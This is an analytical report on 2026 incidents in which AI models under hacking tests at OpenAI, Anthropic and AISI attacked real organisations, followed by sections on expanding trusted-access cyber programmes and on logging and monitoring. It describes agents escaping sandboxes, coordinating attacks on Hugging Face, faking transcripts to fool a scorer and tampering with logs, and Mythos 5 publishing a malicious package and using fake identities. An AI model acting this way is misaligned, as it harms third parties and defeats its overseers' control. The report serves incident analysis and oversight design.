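A second approver can stop an improper request, but nobody made one in the most serious publicly documented incidents of 2026 involving models with reduced safeguards. In July, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that models under test had taken hostile action against real organisations or people. Staff had set up routine tests of hacking ability, and the models went beyond what they had been asked to do.

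All three organisations had switched off the safety classifiers to measure the models' full abilities. As far as the published accounts show, none of the models was a helpful-only version, so removing only some of the safeguards was enough.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks, and let some run for days. In each task, a model must exploit a known software flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves the exploit worked. About 95% of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

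Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox without internet access, but the sandboxes shared one internal service for installing software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents had already misused this service during training in May and June, leaving notes there for one another and using it to reach the internet. In early July their activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing. Within about two days, agents had found a new way to leave messages and a new way to reach the internet.

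METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

On the way there, the agents took over a sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's technology chief told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the customer had left open an endpoint where anyone could run code, and that Modal's own platform was not compromised. The agents also found Hugging Face users' credentials on the public internet. They used these, together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, to run commands on 41 of its production servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they copied four private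 code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. Other agents attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of a research cluster.

The agents did all this to get a better test score, but it didn't raise their score. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But they inferred from the benchmark's published description that an automated scorer would also check whether they had used the specified flaw, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version made no such check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it already had.

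OpenAI describes the search for solutions online as a main cause of the incident, while METR puts more weight on the agents' interest in the scorer. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

The agents' written reasoning suggests that the attack was not a misunderstanding. Their instructions limited them to the specified flaw. METR found that they recognised the attack as out of scope but joined because they expected it to help the group. One agent hesitated over harming a real company, then went ahead when another posted "GO" on the board. A few refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. But of 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly took part.

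Agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions so that a flag they had obtained by cheating would look legitimate. METR found faked outputs in about 7% of the transcripts it examined, all of which were small trials. The agents' reasoning suggested that they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people, but such a transcript could also mislead a person reading it.

OpenAI gives several explanations. Training had sometimes rewarded cheating that nobody caught, and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during one of the research model's training runs. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together, and some did so even when they were meant to work alone. Once they found one another, they were too ready to adopt one another's goals.

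The tasks themselves made the problem worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Many of the unsolved tasks were probably impossible, since the benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be exploited in the intended way. Agents given more room to reason were also more likely to join the board, and hard tasks take more reasoning, so the figures don't separate the effect of impossible tasks from the effect of long ones.

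After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software of OpenAI's commercial products. The technical report calls these experiments preliminary, and the figure is not an average across models. Still, the results suggest that OpenAI had removed more safeguards than the test required. To measure hacking ability, an evaluator has to switch off the filter that blocks exploits, but may not need to remove an instruction to stay within bounds. OpenAI would need to check that such an instruction doesn't lower the score. Even a hundredth of the original rate might be too high with tens of thousands of agents running, since one agent's discovery was enough to draw in hundreds of others.

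METR's inquiry supports much of OpenAI's account, but it was narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, where they examined a period the company had chosen and answered seven questions both sides had agreed on. They could not run the research model and did not investigate how its behaviour arose in training, so the explanation of its origins rests on OpenAI's own evidence. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was misleading.

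### Anthropic's models and Irregular's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, all in tests built by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models' hacking abilities.

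Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. Claude got into real systems using basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords, and it did not need to break out of the test environment to reach them.

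In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, whose name matched a real company's web domain. It attacked the real company instead, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. Anthropic's later assessment adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

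In the second incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code, expecting the fictional company's computers to download it. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had noted that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then reasoned that the internet it could reach must be simulated, partly because the systems' clocks showed the year 2026.

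In the third incident, an internal research model could not reach its assigned target. It scanned roughly 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It ended the attack when it later concluded that the company was real.

In its first explanation, published on 30 July, Anthropic described these cases as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to make the model behave as its developer intends. Claude had been given a false description of its surroundings and ordered to attack. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the newest of the three models had stopped by itself.

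### AISI's open internet connection

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted attacks on two simulated networks. AISI had connected the tests to the internet so that agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In ten of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

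In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer for approval. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code.

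A maintainer recognised the code as malicious and rejected it. A member of the public, suspicious of the code, opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

One agent left public notes offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. In a post about outside testing, OpenAI (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token left in public by another developer's agent, presumably Mythos 5, although nobody had connected the two.

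AISI blames the agents' persistence, the difficulty of the task and its own choices. An error in some prompts led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The prompt listed the networks the agent was allowed to attack, but not what it was allowed to do with its internet connection. AISI had accepted that risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models became more capable. It could not establish when the agents recognised that they were dealing with real people.

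### Why the rates cannot be compared

Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 amount to about 0.004%. AISI's rate was ten in 122, or about 8%, which is roughly 1,900 times as high. This difference does not show that AISI was that much more careless, or that Claude behaved that much worse in AISI's runs.

Anthropic counted runs in which Claude broke into a real organisation's systems, while AISI counted any run with an action outside the permitted scope, including failed attempts. By Anthropic's standard, AISI might have counted few runs or none. Internet access also differed, since Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have obtained it, whereas AISI provided it in all 122 runs.

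Anthropic's count was also incomplete. In August it found transcripts that its first search had missed. They included a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and brought the total to seven runs. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

OpenAI's case doesn't yield a rate because the company withheld the exact number of agents. The 700 attackers were also cooperating, so it makes more sense to treat them as one incident than as 700. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases of agents defying their users' intentions, escaping tests or faking results. These cases show that the problem is not confined to three organisations, but nobody can calculate a probability from them without knowing how many agents ran normally.

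The most useful comparison is between models within AISI's test, where they faced similar conditions. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 (3%). However, some agents used what earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not independent.

### Separating the causes

The incidents had several conditions in common, but in different forms:

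| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifiers | Off | Off | Off |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents found a way out | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Limits in the prompt | Use only the specified flaw | None on where to look for the flag | Networks in scope, but no rules for using the internet |
| Apparently impossible tasks | 198 never solved | Some intended targets unreachable | Some prompts implied no permitted solution |

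Leaving the classifiers on would probably have prevented much of the damage. Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked its three main incidents, and OpenAI says its own would have flagged the ExploitGym answers as unsafe. But the classifiers would also have blocked the hacking that the tests were supposed to measure. A monitor that checks whether a model has gone beyond its assigned targets is more useful for these tests, because it can allow exploits against those targets and stop exploits against other people's computers.

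Cutting off internet access would have prevented the incidents at Irregular and AISI. It was not enough at OpenAI, where the agents had no direct connection but hacked their way online. A sandbox is only as secure as the weakest service connected to it, and tests of hacking ability are likely to use the models most capable of finding that weakness.

Tasks that seemed impossible gave the models a reason to try another approach, but this doesn't fully explain which approach they chose, because AISI saw similar behaviour when the agent had everything it needed to succeed properly. The problem can also arise outside badly made tests. A security team might ask a model to prove that a flaw is exploitable when it isn't, and a persistent agent with relaxed safeguards could respond by trying something the team never authorised.

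The conditions made harmful actions possible and tempting, but not inevitable. Agents in the same situation behaved differently from one another, and some of OpenAI's agents declined to join an attack that most of their peers had joined.

### Anthropic's second explanation

Anthropic moved away from its first view within weeks. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes the incidents as a failure of both operational security and alignment. The company's later assessment also identifies two faults in the models. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

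The evidence for the change is fairly good. Anthropic edited what Mythos 5 had seen and restarted it from several points in the original transcript. When the edits made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same computer outputs one at a time without the preceding events, were much more likely to judge them real. If an honest mistake had been the whole explanation, better evidence should have changed the model's actions more than it did.

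Anthropic also conceded that it should not have based such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude had written. The company examined the models' internal activations too, but describes that evidence as weak.

The new explanation fits the other two models less well. Opus 4.7 accepted that its target was real and assumed, without checking, that the exercise included it. It went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a better prompt might have prevented much of the harm. When Anthropic reran parts of the internal research model's transcript, that model continued the attack most of the time. It had looked like the best behaved because it stopped in July, but that may have been luck.

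The operational explanation still has some merit. OpenAI reports that one of its models, also tested by Irregular, attacked a real website that happened to share a name with a fictional target. Two developers' models made much the same error in the same faulty environment, which suggests that the environment was a large part of the problem. It could equally mean that both developers train models that are too willing to continue.

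An operational failure explains how Claude reached real companies, and Anthropic is probably right that proper isolation would have prevented its incidents. But it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real, or why Mythos 5 was so hard to persuade. Anthropic's later account explains those points more convincingly, and the company had little incentive to exaggerate it because it reflects worse on its models. It is still a developer's study of its own products, though. Anthropic has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently, with access to staff and a wider range of transcripts.

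Anthropic found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. In a related experiment, it deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations, that model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Anthropic's released models did not do this to the same degree. The experiment shows that flawed training can produce this kind of behaviour, but doesn't prove that flawed training caused it in July.

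### What each organisation changed

OpenAI shut down the research model and locked away its weights. It removed the shared package service from its test environment and began running high-risk work inside stronger sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls, the second of which is meant to hold if agents defeat the first. A monitor must now read the model's chain of thought in every test where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to give them.

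These changes delayed OpenAI's training work. The company paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It added a classifier that blocks a model's action if the model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gets internet access. Outside testers who use unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards now have to commit to isolating the sandbox by default, verifying the isolation before every test, having the model try to escape under close supervision before the real work begins, and confirming that each challenge has a solution.

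Under one of Anthropic's new rules, which takes almost no effort to follow, testers should write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access. The instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, whereas the statement would be false and may lead the model to treat real systems as simulated.

The rules for testers don't yet cover everyone with similar access. Anthropic says Mythos 5 also runs without cyber safeguards for approved partners, and in August the company was still developing companion practices for them. Those partners may have live customer systems that the model can reach, so a clear statement of scope is at least as important for them as for an evaluator.

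In August, AISI promised to require its staff to justify internet access each time, restrict which addresses agents can reach, and check that tasks can be solved in the intended way. It also planned monitoring that could block an action during a test. On 1 October, it published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. Three weeks later, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack on the open-source project, now describing the attempt as a matter of "alignment failures".

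Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Results from newer models are mixed. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But in September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned software supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. Evaluators preparing a sandbox for the next model therefore cannot assume that it will behave better than the last one.

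## Whether access spreads beyond its first purpose

AISI left its July tests connected to the internet because it had accepted that risk with weaker models and did not reconsider in time. A trusted-access programme can also expand beyond its original justification, which is called scope creep. It may admit more users, allow more uses of the model, or loosen its entry requirements.

Some of this growth is announced, so outsiders can object to it, but some happens without anyone deciding on it. For example, if a hospital's approval covers every account it holds and the hospital then hires 50 people, the programme gains 50 users whom neither the hospital nor the developer chose to admit.

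### How a wiretapping law reached the internet

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, requires American telephone companies to build networks that allow court-ordered wiretaps. Congress exempted "information services", such as email. But it let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, extend the requirement to services that replaced a substantial portion of local telephone service, if that was in the public interest.

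In 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to extend CALEA to internet services. In 2005 the FCC ruled that the law covered broadband providers that run their own networks, and internet calling services that connect to the ordinary telephone system. A second order, in 2006, confirmed that both had to comply by May 2007.

Universities and other objectors challenged the extension in court. They argued that CALEA's exemption for information services had to cover broadband because the FCC had recently classified broadband as an information service under a different law. In *American Council on Education v. FCC* (2006), a federal appeals court upheld the extension by two votes to one. The majority thought the two laws differed enough for the FCC to read them differently. The dissenting judge thought the exemption plainly covered broadband and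 that only Congress could change that.

The same court had been stricter in 2000, when it threw out several extra surveillance features that the FCC had required of telephone companies. The FCC reinstated them two years later with a fuller explanation.

The FCC narrowed an exemption in CALEA deliberately, using a power that Congress had written into the law. It published its proposals, took comments and defended the result in court. The change let police tap more networks, but they still needed a court order, and the grounds for tapping stayed the same.

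### OpenAI's programme

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February that aimed to reduce how often honest security workers were blocked. Teams that wanted a more permissive model could only express interest in an invitation-only scheme. OpenAI argued that other companies would soon offer many capable models, some of them open-weight, and that defenders should have OpenAI's models first.

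Less than ten weeks later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Users in the highest new tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less. They had to pass further verification, and OpenAI warned that it might restrict zero data retention. OpenAI said it did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The announcement gives no results from the pilot. Its figure of more than 3,000 serious flaws fixed comes from Codex Security, a separate scanning product.

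OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 companies that had signed up for its programme, eight of them banks or investment firms. Governments followed within weeks. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that OpenAI began signing up members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. At the end of April, OpenAI opened the programme to vetted American agencies at every level, down to local offices. Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said in Gold's *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that the company should not reserve such help for "the Fortune 50".

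In May, OpenAI gave a limited group of critical-infrastructure defenders a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. From 1 June, OpenAI required individuals using its most permissive models to protect their accounts against phishing.

The purpose of the programme changed most in June. OpenAI's help page had barred members from building the models into products or extending access to customers. On 22 June, the company launched a partner programme that let selected security vendors use GPT-5.5 with relaxed safeguards in what they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*. Companies had used the model mainly for their own defence, but these vendors could now use it on their customers' systems. In August, OpenAI named 16 partners and opened both new Daybreak tiers to them (*Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, 2026). The customers still could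 not use the model directly.

Those tiers, Blue and Red, removed more safeguards than before. OpenAI said defenders had less and less time before attackers used AI at scale, but acknowledged that reducing safeguards brings risks from misuse and misalignment. OpenAI also required hardware security keys for individual accounts from 1 September. Axios notes that the announcement came days after OpenAI delayed Astra because the model reached critical hacking ability in tests.

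According to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, including defence and law enforcement organisations, were using Daybreak by 3 September. OpenAI does not explain what the police use it for. A police force has its own network to protect, but it may also want to get into a suspect's phone, and the programme's rules on "authorised" work do not specify whether a warrant would count as authorisation.

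A week later, in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI promised Daybreak Blue to every verified federal, state, local and tribal government entity in the United States. This is the clearest case of a weaker entry condition, because OpenAI asks a company about its security work and its ability to do it, whereas a town council apparently has to prove only that it is a government entity. In November, OpenAI set a stricter condition for GPT-6 Cyber, which even members of Red need separate approval to use.

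OpenAI seems to have changed one limit without announcing it. In May, it listed credential theft among the activities that its safeguards would still block for approved users, and Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* reported that this applied to the highest tier too. In August, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6-Cyber writing the program described earlier, which decrypts a browser's login cookies. The company could reply that an authorised tester who copies a cookie isn't stealing it, but the limit would then depend on the user's intent rather than on what the model writes, and intent is much harder to check.

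### Anthropic's programme

Reports disagree about how many organisations first had Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named 11 outside partners on 7 April and mentioned over 40 further organisations, at least 51 in total. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) counted about 40, probably leaving out the named partners. Anthropic later gave the number as "roughly 50". It added about 150 more on 2 June, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200.

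The June group came from more than 15 countries and included power, water and healthcare organisations. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic said it was granting access because other companies would probably have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. It also predicted that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need the most advanced tools.

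Access to the newest models then stopped. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the US government told Anthropic to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying. A developer can evidently withdraw a hosted model from everyone at once, so growth in access is easier to reverse than growth in wiretapping equipment. But this withdrawal took a government order, which was unrelated to any limit in Anthropic's own programme.

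Anthropic promised a separate Cyber Verification Program in April, and it was running by late May. At first it covered only Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* excluded organisations with zero data retention. Anthropic later let API customers join through a separate workspace that kept data. Since October, organisations with an exemption from retention have been able to use the programme without storing anything.

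In August, Anthropic began running Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, its code-scanning product. On 6 October it opened Defense Access, including Mythos models, to individuals on ordinary paid plans. In six months, access to Mythos-class models with relaxed safeguards had spread from about 50 organisations to anyone with a subscription, suitable security work and a government photo ID. However, the first partners, the Glasswing members, could use the model for penetration testing, which Defense Access does not cover. Anthropic will tighten the login rules for that tier in December.

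The October rules let access spread in two ways. On a Team plan, approval applies to every user and an administrator cannot restrict it, so a company's marketing staff get the same relaxed safeguards as its security staff. Each tier also includes new models as Anthropic releases them, so an organisation approved when Mythos 5.1 was the strongest model on offer can now use Mythos 5.2 under the same approval. Access can therefore become more dangerous even if the number of users and the permitted purposes stay the same.

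### What the Glasswing partners found

The best evidence for widening access is the number of flaws that early users found. Anthropic's May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), states that Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of which were high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

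The partners' total is hard to check because most details were still secret, to give software owners time to fix the flaws. Anthropic published more about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it reported there as high or critical. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the rating. If the same share of the rest deserved it, the scan would have found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws.

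Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to maintainers of open-source projects, who had fixed 75, or 14%. Many of the reports were recent, and a typical repair took two weeks. But several maintainers said they were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Giving another thousand people a tool for finding flaws in open-source software would do little to help volunteers who already have more reports than they can handle.

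Companies that repair their own code do better. In three weeks, Claude Security customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. This is a good reason to make defensive tools widely available, but a weaker reason to expand access to models with safeguards removed, because Opus 4.7 was a public model.

### Worn-down exclusions or a staged plan

Some exclusions have already been dropped or relaxed, which someone who distrusts these programmes could cite as evidence that access spreads. OpenAI dropped its ban on use in customers' products within months, and Anthropic has partly lifted its exclusion of customers with zero data retention. Anthropic lists products that let customers write their own prompts as "not yet available", which suggests that it expects to allow them.

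Demand is part of the explanation. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that competitive advantage in security now depends partly on access to models. Every firm without access therefore has a commercial reason to ask for it, and the developers earn money by granting it. Baker's argument about fairness also sets no obvious limit on who should get access, because there will always be a smaller organisation that lacks it and has something to defend.

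The developers can answer that they never promised to keep their programs small. When Project Glasswing launched, its stated goal was to let users deploy Mythos-class models safely and at scale. OpenAI called its February scheme a pilot and said it would change with experience. As both companies admitted more people, they required less of a special case for admission but stricter account security.

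I think the developers' account describes 2026 more accurately. Nearly all the growth was public, and much of it was announced in advance. But CALEA's extension was also public, and it still left people with less protection than the 1994 exemption had seemed to offer.

The claim that each expansion followed evidence is less convincing. Anthropic published Glasswing's results 11 days before admitting 150 more organisations, but those results measured how useful the model was, not how often members had misused it or lost control of their credentials. They also left out the unauthorised group that had reached Mythos Preview in April. Even a programme that finds 10,000 flaws can be too large to run safely, because each added account raises the chance that thieves compromise at least one. In its announcements, neither company names a result that would make it stop expanding.

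### Expiry, renewal and published counts

American wiretapping law has better limits on use than on equipment. CALEA itself has no expiry date, but a federal wiretap order lasts at most 30 days, after which investigators have to apply to a judge again. The courts also publish the number of wiretaps every year, which is how Blaze could show that encryption was not defeating them. The AI programmes have little of this:

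| | OpenAI's Daybreak | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | US federal wiretap orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval expires | No date stated | No date stated | After 30 days at most |
| Renewal | None stated | None stated | New application to a judge |
| Published count | 2,000 organisations and workspaces in September | None, though Anthropic gave totals for Glasswing | Yearly |
| Cap on users in each organisation | None stated | 75 or 25 in the upper tiers, no default cap in the lowest | Not applicable |

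An expiry date on a key or contract does not necessarily end access. Anthropic's API keys expire after seven days, but the customer can create a new one without anyone asking whether the customer still needs access. OpenAI's agreement with the US government, which sets prices and support, ends on 31 December 2028, but OpenAI does not say that approvals for Daybreak will end with it.

Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that breaks its policies. That does not help when a company has closed its security team and forgotten to give up its approval, because an unused account produces no such activity until someone steals it.

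OpenAI's published count is useful but rough. It adds organisations and workspaces together, although one company may have several workspaces, and it does not separate the Blue tier from the more dangerous Red tier. Publishing a count for each tier every few months would let outsiders see which kind of access was growing.

It would make more sense to require renewal whenever a tier gains a substantially stronger model than to require it once a year. Yearly renewal would catch forgotten approvals, but models are improving quickly enough to change a lot between renewals. OpenAI in effect took the first approach by requiring separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber. A hospital's security team, for example, might have to confirm who still needs access and what they use it for. A monitor that runs all day could keep its existing model while the developer reviewed its access to the new one, so a late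 form would not leave the hospital unprotected.

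## Whether logs and review catch misuse

When a hospital renews its approval, it can describe its use of the model however it likes. The developer can check that description only by having someone read the records of that use.

### What an audit needs

An auditor needs a complete record of requests and answers, including those involving the developer's staff. Neither the account holder nor the model should be able to change it. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs, and the intruders in Athens kept their commands out of the telephone exchanges' logs.

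Each request must also be traceable to a person. According to OpenAI's technical report, many research workloads shared one credential for the internal package service that agents later abused. A log entry under that credential would not by itself identify the agent responsible. OpenAI stopped giving the credential to new workloads in early July, after agents had used it to obtain administrator rights. An automated monitor sends requests without a person typing them, so a named employee should be responsible for its credential.

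Reviewers should not report to the people they review, and they need supervision too, because they can read customers' secrets. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that only a small group of approved staff may read a business customer's stored conversations, and that a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

Someone also has to be able to cut access quickly. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of its alert on 28 July. OpenAI took longer after its alert on 19 July, when it stopped the active tests and began blocking the benchmark across the company. Staff reported that every workload using that family of research models had shut down by 23 July, but OpenAI then found another version and shut it down on 29 July. It is now building a tool that can halt evaluations by workload, agent or task. A developer with thousands of approved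 accounts needs a similar tool, preferably one that can restore the safeguards on one account without ending the customer's ordinary service.

### Nine true alarms and a thousand false ones

Misuse of approved accounts is probably rare, which makes it hard to find. As a hypothetical example, suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 requests are misuse, and that a monitor catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. The monitor catches nine cases and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. At ten minutes per alarm, a person would need about 168 hours to check them all, or about four weeks of full-time work.

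Catching all ten cases would hardly help, because the reviewer would still have to check 1,000 false alarms. Reducing false alarms would help much more. If the monitor wrongly flagged only 0.01% of innocent requests, about one alarm in 12 would be real.

Red-team traffic makes the problem far worse. Most customers never ask for a working exploit, so a request for one stands out, but an approved tester may ask for them routinely. If the monitor flagged 20% of permitted requests, it would raise about 200,000 false alarms for the same nine true ones. The developer could make the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor would also miss misuse, because permitted requests and misuse look alike.

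A monitor that checks targets would distinguish misuse from permitted testing much better than one that does not. However, it would need a list of permitted targets, which Anthropic does not require red teams to submit.

The developer can also judge whole accounts instead of single requests. Suppose the million requests came from 1,000 accounts, and a thief using one of them sent all ten bad ones. A monitor that read each account's full history and wrongly flagged 1% of honest accounts would raise about ten false alarms, few enough for one person to investigate properly. This fails if the thief spreads the work over many accounts, unless the monitor can also compare accounts. Both kinds of monitoring require someone to keep the requests long enough to read them together.

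### How the three testing incidents came to light

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, in which models under test attacked real organisations or people, offer a rare chance to compare how detection worked. All three were running hacking tests, so the red-team problem fully applied to them.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful activity | Breach of Hugging Face began 11 July | Earliest of the first three incidents in April | Began 25 July |
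| What exposed it | Alert about unusual use of credentials, 19 July | Review of old transcripts, begun 23 July | Alert about data leaving the network, 28 July |
| Delay | Eight days | About three months | Detected on the fourth day |
| Whether victims noticed first | Hugging Face did | Neither of the two that Anthropic could reach had noticed | A maintainer rejected the malicious code, but AISI's own alert exposed the incident |

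OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to the hacking test and saw that the agents were using the message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop.

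OpenAI does not give their reasons, but a hacking test produces suspicious traffic, so staff could easily have mistaken a real alarm for permitted work. On 5 July, another alert revealed that agents had administrator control of the package service. The June responders had seen the message board, but the leaders handling the July response did not know about it. Testing resumed two days after the July alert.

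Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed only after someone had notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). OpenAI connected its models to the break-in on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials.

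OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it was not running them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring during the investigation, when it knew what to look for. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and in June they had let the test continue.

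A new rule addresses that second problem. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging worrying activity. For the most severe alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and are expected to pause the work if they can't. The two steps take about an hour in total, well under the five hours and 18 minutes that GPT-6.2 Astra needed for its fastest break-in to AISI's simulated network. Staff who are uncertain are now expected to pause, whereas in June uncertainty may have led them to carry on. The rule depends on severe alerts being rare, and would be unworkable if the monitor raised 1,000 of them a week.

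Anthropic, by contrast, had the evidence, but nobody had recognised it. The company had switched off its usual misuse monitoring for these tests and reviewed the old transcripts only after OpenAI's disclosure. It then found all three incidents within a day. PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the malicious package that Mythos 5 published, but apparently nobody had traced it to Anthropic. A later search found another incident, from January, that the first review had missed.

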